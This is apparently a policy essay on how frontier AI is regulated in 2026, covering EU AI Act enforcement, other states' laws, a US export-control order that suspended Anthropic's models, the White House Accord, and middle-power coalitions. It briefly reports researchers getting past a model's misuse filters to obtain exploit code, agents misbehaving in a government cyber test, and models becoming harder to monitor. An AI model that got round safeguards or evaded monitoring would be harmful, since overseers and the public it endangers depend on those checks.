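Most governments have written some provisions. Sixteen jurisdictions cover at least three of the areas according to the paper's abstract, or fifteen according to its conclusion. But only 85 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, although EU law applies in two of them, France and Germany.

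Testing provisions have even less legal force. Of 136 provisions, six are in binding law, and 90 let the company or agency concerned assess itself. Most name a kind of test without saying what would count as failing it. The paper's abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer, but the body lists Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as one. That article mostly supports voluntary certification and asks companies offering high-impact AI to try to obtain it, so the abstract is probably closer to the truth.

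South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, still comes closest to the EU's. It requires companies to assess and manage a model's risks if the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, uses state-of-the-art technology and could have severe effects. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations has extra duties in the EU but does not have these risk duties in Korea. The largest Korean fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the duties will stay vague until officials write the detailed rules.

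Britain has 44 provisions in the survey, twelve of them binding. All twelve are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Brazil's courts must report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. That is one of only three reporting rules in the survey with both a deadline and a consequence, and the other two are European. Governments mostly regulate whoever they already had power over, such as banks, online platforms and their own courts. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

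The survey is a working paper, and its counts should be read with care. A provision is roughly one section of a document, so a long guideline can contain more provisions than a short statute. The researchers based their four areas partly on the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. They left out defence and national security, and stopped collecting three days before the Commission's new powers took effect. They also studied texts more than practice. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, they classed the central bank's AI guidance as soft law, although a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

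### What the EU asks of a frontier developer

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of how developers on Hugging Face are responding to the AI Act, lists the Act's basic duties for companies that offer general-purpose models. A developer must keep technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The developer of a free open-source model without systemic risk needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

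Frontier developers have further duties because their models exceed the Act's threshold for systemic risk. A company can argue that its model is an exception. Otherwise it must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act does not require outside testing.

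The Code of Practice turns these duties into procedures. According to *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), a company writes a Safety and Security Framework, tests each model before release, sends the AI Office a Model Report, and reports incidents by deadlines that depend on their severity.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the EU's AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the EU's AI Act, and China's leading developers were not on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign can show that they comply with the Act in another way, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

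Signing the Code may not have required companies to change much. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the safety measures with what leading companies already did or had promised voluntarily, and found precedents for most of them. The Code also has less legal force than a formal European standard would. A company can cite the Code as evidence of compliance, but only a formal standard would create a legal presumption that the company complies, and none exists for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it.

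### What Brussels has delayed and what it has enforced

That change was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, moved to August 2028. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands, thinks the package changed little and only gave Brussels more time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

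The repeated delays, which Leicht cites as a sign that the European route is failing, are a weaker sign of failure for frontier AI. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on schedule a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict access to the market, and fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). At the rate of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion.

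So far the Commission has asked developers for information, but it does not appear to have fined a frontier developer, forced an evaluation or restricted a model's sale. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in Europe, found the approach before August "very cooperative". Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

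An open letter from The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders that month to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The attack on Hugging Face shows why this is a problem. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). OpenAI may not have been required to report it, because the attack involved unreleased models and the reporting duty applies to models on the European market. A law that applies only once a model is on sale can miss accidents during testing.

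The Commission may also lack the staff to check much. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission buys some outside help, including through a contract with METR on methods for assessing loss of control. Developers complain of uncertainty, and the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) wrote in September that many of the issues that matter most to them were still unclear.

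The EU AI Act binds frontier developers in the sense that they have to respond to EU regulators, which no other middle power can yet make them do. Whether the Act changes any model is still unknown. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, warns of significant compliance costs for American companies, but a company could spend all of that money on lawyers and documents without changing a model.

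### One model, two sets of papers

European rules could spread because other governments copy them or because companies apply them everywhere. Governments have copied little so far: CEPA, a Washington think tank, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, along with two laws in Peru. Schwab and colleagues found that the Act's category of high-risk systems had spread to other jurisdictions, but none had adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* therefore describes the Act's influence abroad as experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions try different rules and learn from one another.

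Whether companies will apply the rules everywhere is harder to predict. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought this most likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed its rules for those systems.

Christoph argued in an April 2026 essay, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, that a developer need only vary its paperwork. Christoph contrasts the AI Act with the GDPR, which led companies to rebuild how they stored and processed data and left them no reason to keep a weaker system running elsewhere. Iradukunda, of the African research group ILINA, had argued in October 2025 that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself. The two disagree less than it seems, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where European rules might require changes to the model if the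 EU specifies them early enough.

A European requirement should spread if applying it everywhere costs the developer less than keeping a separate version for Europe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the EU requires a safety report. Giving the same report to other regulators would cost the developer $2 million a year in legal advice and exposed secrets, while withholding it would cost nothing, so the developer would give it only to the EU.

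Suppose the EU wants models to be unable to help someone make a pathogen. The developer could remove the relevant biology papers from the training data, but the model would then be less useful to biologists, and the developer would lose $24 million a year in sales outside Europe. To keep those sales, it would have to train a second model from scratch, which might cost $500 million. It would do better to sell the safer model to everyone.

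But the developer has cheaper ways to meet the same demand. It could train the finished model to refuse dangerous questions and keep a version without this training for other markets. Or it could put a filter around the model and switch it on only for European customers.

| European requirement | Cost of applying it everywhere | Cost of a separate version | Does it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the regulator | $2m | Almost nothing | No |
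| Filter around the model | $24m | $1m | No |
| Refusals added after the main training | $24m | $15m | No, but narrowly |
| Dangerous material removed before training | $24m | $500m | Yes |

So Iradukunda is right about safeguards built in early, and Christoph is right about paperwork and about safeguards that a developer can switch off by country. The Code leaves developers much of the choice between these methods, which favours Christoph. The result also depends heavily on lost sales. If refusals cost only $10 million in sales outside Europe, developers would apply them worldwide too. Developers already use many safeguards worldwide, but they do so because a pathogen released anywhere would be a disaster for them, not because of European law.

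The effects of testing could spread further than the table suggests. A developer that finds a serious flaw during a test required by the EU will probably fix it for everyone, if only because failing to do so would be hard to defend in an American court.

Nobody has yet published an example of a developer retraining a model because of the AI Act. If one appeared, it would be hard to tell whether the AI Act had caused the retraining, because California's 2025 law also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and most of them are based there.

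### What a smaller state would lack

A smaller state could easily copy the text of the AI Act, but it would not have the EU's 450 million consumers. In the example, applying the strictest safeguard everywhere costs the developer $24 million a year. If it earns $10 million a year in Singapore and Singapore alone demands the safeguard, it will leave. Large fines don't help, because a developer can avoid them by leaving. Small fines, like Korea's $20,000, hardly matter to a frontier developer, since Anthropic earned that much roughly every ten seconds in the third quarter of 2026.

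Several countries could make the demand together. If five countries were each worth $10 million a year to the developer, it would lose $50 million a year by leaving and would do better to comply. They could do this without passing laws, by writing the same requirement into their government contracts for AI. But if the developer left, each country would be tempted to be the first to let it back in.

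A small state can also use the EU's work. Christoph wants every Model Report to include a standard summary of which version the developer tested, how much access the testers had, what methods they used and which hazards they covered. An Australian regulator could then judge the test without repeating it, and the developer could send it the report with very little effort. The paperwork would spread after all, because other governments would ask for it. Christoph thinks this suits countries that import AI better than those hoping to build their own testing industry, so it might suit Singapore less well.

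Iradukunda suggests that countries keep records of serious incidents using the Code's categories and share them with the AI Office, which can question the developer and order changes. This could let a Kenyan regulator get action against a company it has no power over, but Brussels would decide which complaints to pursue.

### Why other governments' rules are lighter

Competition between hubs probably doesn't explain the light rules elsewhere, because there is little sign in the main cases that governments are loosening rules to win developers from one another.

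Japan's 2025 AI law carries no penalties, and none of the 25 Japanese provisions in the survey is in binding law. But a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Under a June 2026 guideline, companies selling generative AI to the government must have it checked before release and again after a major update. Japanese ministries used informal guidance on other industries for decades before there were AI developers to attract.

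South Korea passed a binding law even though Japan and Singapore kept to voluntary guidance, the opposite of what we would expect in a regulatory race to the bottom. The law's high threshold and tiny fines could be concessions to industry, but perhaps more to Korean developers such as Naver and LG than to OpenAI. Critics blame pressure from Washington for the delay to Britain's AI bill. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's government avoids a general AI law because its priority is turning research into business. The expert thought Canada's voluntary code carried little weight because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

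The EU's own delay of some AI rules comes closer to a race to loosen regulation, since its supporters justified it partly as protecting Europe's competitiveness. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. The delay mainly benefits companies that build or use AI for purposes such as hiring, and the EU left the duties on frontier developers in place.

Chile, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the strictest rules, but none has passed them. In Chile, academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the government's text at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Schwab and colleagues noticed that countries with larger AI industries tend to prefer voluntary rules, but could not say why. Possible reasons are that countries compete to attract AI companies, that companies already based there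 lobby against strict rules, or that a strict bill has few consequences for a government until it passes.

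## How far American control of access limits other states

EU or Kenyan law affects a frontier model only if the developer is allowed to sell the model there. In June 2026 the American government showed that it could withdraw that permission in an afternoon.

### Eighteen days in June

In early April Anthropic gave about fifty organisations a preview of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could repair their own code before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body with access.

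On 9 June Anthropic released the next version in two forms. Fable 5 had strong filters against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

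Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by getting past Fable 5's filters. They persuaded the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tried could write the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Britain got no exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a source close to Trump who said there was "zero chance" of one. Miller (2026), in *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy*, reports that the British government denied that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had asked for one.

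On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, all of them American. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Winter-Levy and colleagues write that the administration barred a public release. OpenAI says the administration requested the limit, and it complied while objecting that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

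The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration had approved it.

The US government's order took a model off the market within hours, and before the order was lifted, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. No foreign tester is known to have had an effect like this. The new filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic is right that the technique was never dangerous, the government forced a change that did little for safety.

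### A new reading of export law

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs an export licence for something. The department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but had never written one this broad.

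Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department applied them in new ways by treating the model itself as controlled technology and treating letting a foreigner use it over the internet as an export. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

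AISI normally tests American models by connecting to the developer's servers. If remote access is an export, the Commerce Department can require a licence for each test. Testing from AISI's San Francisco office would not avoid this, because the June letter also covered foreigners in the United States. If the older reading is correct and remote access is not an export, the US government can ask developers not to share a model with Britain, but it would need another legal power to forbid them from doing so.

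An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The department has since lifted the controls, so the court may have nothing left to decide, and whether such a letter is lawful could remain unsettled until the department issues another.

### What foreign testers lost

British testers seem to have lost little in June. AISI had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, in an effort that took thousands of hours across several organisations. It had access to Mythos 5 by 25 July, when agents running on that model began to misbehave in its cyber test. The EU fared worse, losing its access to Mythos within days of being offered it, after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

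AISI's work also had little effect on the order. Anthropic pointed out in its defence that no tester, including AISI, had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the order stood. Anthropic got it lifted by working with American officials, and CAISI, the American testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic then promised the US government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, computing power and quick notice of serious jailbreaks, but made no matching promise to Britain.

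Kelly reports that the September request for developers to hold models back from AISI came from the White House's cyber office. The office wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request delays partners' access rather than banning it, but delayed access can be worth very little. An executive order of 2 June calls for developers to submit models voluntarily for thirty days of testing before release. If a developer gives Washington those thirty days and launches the next day, a tester who has to wait gets the model at the same time as the public.

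The queue did not always prevent Britain from testing models before release. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it came out in early September, according to the Cabinet Office statement Kelly quotes. But an American official said later that month that the policy covered every new frontier model. Perhaps American testers had finished with Astra early, or the official exaggerated.

Washington reversed each of its own restrictions, lifting controls on Fable 5 after eighteen days and on GPT-5.6 after thirteen. None of the restrictions looks like punishment for an unwelcome finding by a foreign tester. But three weeks without access is long enough for a tester to miss a release, since Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 exactly three weeks apart.

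The EU's legal powers would not have protected it either. The AI Office can examine a model without the developer's consent, but that power depends mainly on the developer wanting to sell in Europe. When Washington stops the sale, the developer no longer risks losing European sales by refusing.

The same unpredictability gives developers, and perhaps some American officials, a reason to want a tester outside the American government. The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, which is supposed to be independent within the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A British finding on whether a model is safe might be easier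 to believe than one from a centre under that kind of pressure, though Britain would still need American permission to make the finding.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It is voluntary and covers companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

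*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That was fair in September, when the commitments had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December. The six companies, now with SpaceX in place of xAI, are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies' boards will conduct reviews in January.

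A company can break a voluntary commitment, and the Accord appears to set no penalty for doing so. But in June OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to, two weeks after Anthropic had received an order. A request from a government that can issue such orders carries more weight than one from the British government, and this may be enough to make the companies hire their auditors on time.

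### Could a foreign auditor qualify?

The White House has not said publicly whether auditors have to be American, or who will approve the ones companies choose.

An auditor who checks how a company controls its AI agents needs access to unreleased models, logs and security arrangements. Under the June letter, showing a foreigner the model required a licence, so a British firm, or an American firm with a Canadian on the team, could have suddenly lost its access. A developer choosing an auditor in December 2026 would remember that, and could easily avoid the risk by hiring an American firm.

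The kind of work also differs. An audit of internal controls checks whether a company does what it says it does, such as monitoring its agents, letting its safety team stop a release and telling the board about incidents. AISI and Singapore's accredited firms mostly test what a model or a product does. Large accounting firms have long experience of auditing controls, and one of them, PwC, has a Singapore firm on the accredited list. But an American developer that wanted PwC would more likely hire PwC's American firm.

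Foreign methods have a better chance than foreign auditors. METR already uses Britain's Inspect software, and nobody needs a licence to read a published test. The short timetable also helps, because whoever writes minimum standards in under two months will have to borrow from existing texts, much as the EU in 2002 adopted accounting standards that a board in London had already written. Britain published its list of urgent technical practices for frontier developers in October, in time to be used. There is no sign yet that the Americans have adopted any of it, and a company that adopted a British practice through the Accord might never mention where it came from.

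This influence would be weak, because Britain could not require the practice or check that companies followed it, and Washington could drop it from the next version.

### What states are trying together

#### Britain and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, said that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that systems which improve themselves without human direction could be close. The Prime Minister's Office set out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

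The Compact is only a few days old. It has no published text, and no other country appears to have joined yet. The harder problem is that its forum, the G20, includes the United States and China and works by consensus, so either can block a joint statement or water it down. The American government used its 2026 presidency to ask members not to regulate AI. Krasodomski had already argued that Britain needs both powers on board, and Chatham House wrote in July that minimum global rules are a "non-starter" without the United States and its companies.

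Britain could make the Compact easy to sign by asking for no more than the White House Accord does. American companies would then change nothing, although Chinese and European developers might have to. If Britain asks for more, such as testing by a body the developer did not choose, Trump would have to accept a requirement that he has not imposed at home. A promise to report serious incidents to every affected country would fall between the two. It would add to the Accord, whose published outline covers what companies must set up in more detail than what they must tell other governments. Washington might accept it, because American systems are also at risk from other countries' models.

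Britain has also made its domestic rules depend on other states' consent by putting the Compact before its own law. If the talks drag on, it will have neither the Compact nor a law.

#### Canadian calls for a coalition

The Canadian idea is at an earlier stage. A few days after the June order, policy advisers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts wrote under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some of the advisers wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to create an authority over AI companies that would be separate from the United States and China, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. They were building on a speech at Davos in which Prime Minister Mark Carney had urged middle powers to act together. One adviser complained that little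 had followed from it.

There is nothing yet for governments to join, since the meeting produced no list of duties or members. The same adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development tomorrow, "nothing would happen", since Canada has too little to bargain with alone. Carney reportedly agreed at the G7 that the United States could lead a coalition on AI.

An advocate just back from California told the meeting that many people at the leading developers distrusted the American government and wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". BetaKit could not name the speaker under the rules of the event, and staff who say this in private may not speak for their employers. If the claim is true, a coalition could find allies inside the companies it wants to influence. But those employees could not have given a Canadian tester access to Mythos 5 in June either.

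#### Pooling what governments buy

Brookings proposes a plan that needs less agreement from the great powers. Europe, Japan and South Korea would each commit a fixed share of public purchasing, in areas such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, to suppliers from within the group, and would open their tenders to one another's companies. Members would get access to shared computing and models in proportion to what they contributed. A supermajority would approve big decisions, so that no single country could block them.

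A government can decide what it buys without asking Washington. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, or 13.6% of the EU's GDP, and the EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion of public money for new AI data centres. World trade rules limit how far a government can favour particular countries' suppliers. Brookings urges governments to explore the national security exceptions to these rules, but warns that they do not give blanket permission for protectionism.

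The proposal is about independence, and it treats safety mainly as one concern for buyers of power-grid software. But the same governments could refuse to buy any frontier model that had not passed an agreed test. If the EU's public bodies spent 0.1% of their purchasing on such models, that would be €2 billion, or about 3.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Several developers would share the money, but it would be enough for them to take a test seriously.

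So far no government has adopted the plan. The EU has proposed a law that would let public buyers weigh factors other than price when choosing cloud and AI services, but Brookings considers the proposal a small step. Japan has a suitable first project in Noetra, a venture with 44 investors that is building models for robots and industry, but Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

Washington could put conditions on those chips. Brookings expects some reaction of this kind, and it may have already begun. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft concerned Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips and minerals, whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. It warned that a signatory could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict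 with American ones. The likely target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. But the draft does not mention China, and a middle-power buying club might also count as duplicative. Reuters could not establish whether the letter had been sent.

### Having the tests ready

Supporters of all three efforts can reply that the great powers may change their minds, and that somebody should have the tests ready if they do. Nuclear test monitoring is a precedent. In 1976, when the superpowers were not close to banning all nuclear tests, Sweden proposed an international group of experts on detecting nuclear explosions with earthquake sensors. The group spent two decades working out how to share and analyse the data, and ran full-scale trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban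 Treaty in 1996, they built its monitoring system largely on that work.

The nuclear test-ban treaty also shows the limits of preparation. The United States and China signed it but never ratified it, and it has still not entered into force. Its monitoring network operates anyway and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests, because a sensor in Sweden can pick up an explosion in Asia without anyone's permission. An AI tester in London, by contrast, cannot test an unreleased American model unless the developer, and now the US government, allows it.

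Tests for AI also go out of date much faster. The physics of an underground explosion was the same in 1996 as in 1976, whereas AISI has had to keep replacing its cyber tests as models solved them. A coalition that wanted a test ready for 2029 would have to keep rebuilding it on current models, which requires access it lacks. Without that access, it could practise on Chinese open-weight models, but this would leave it some months behind.

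The June dispute suggests a possible use for such a test. Washington and Anthropic disagreed about whether one jailbreak was serious, and Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Britain's testers have been breaking safeguards since 2023 and could have written something similar. If they want governments to use a British standard, they need to write it before the American one is finished.
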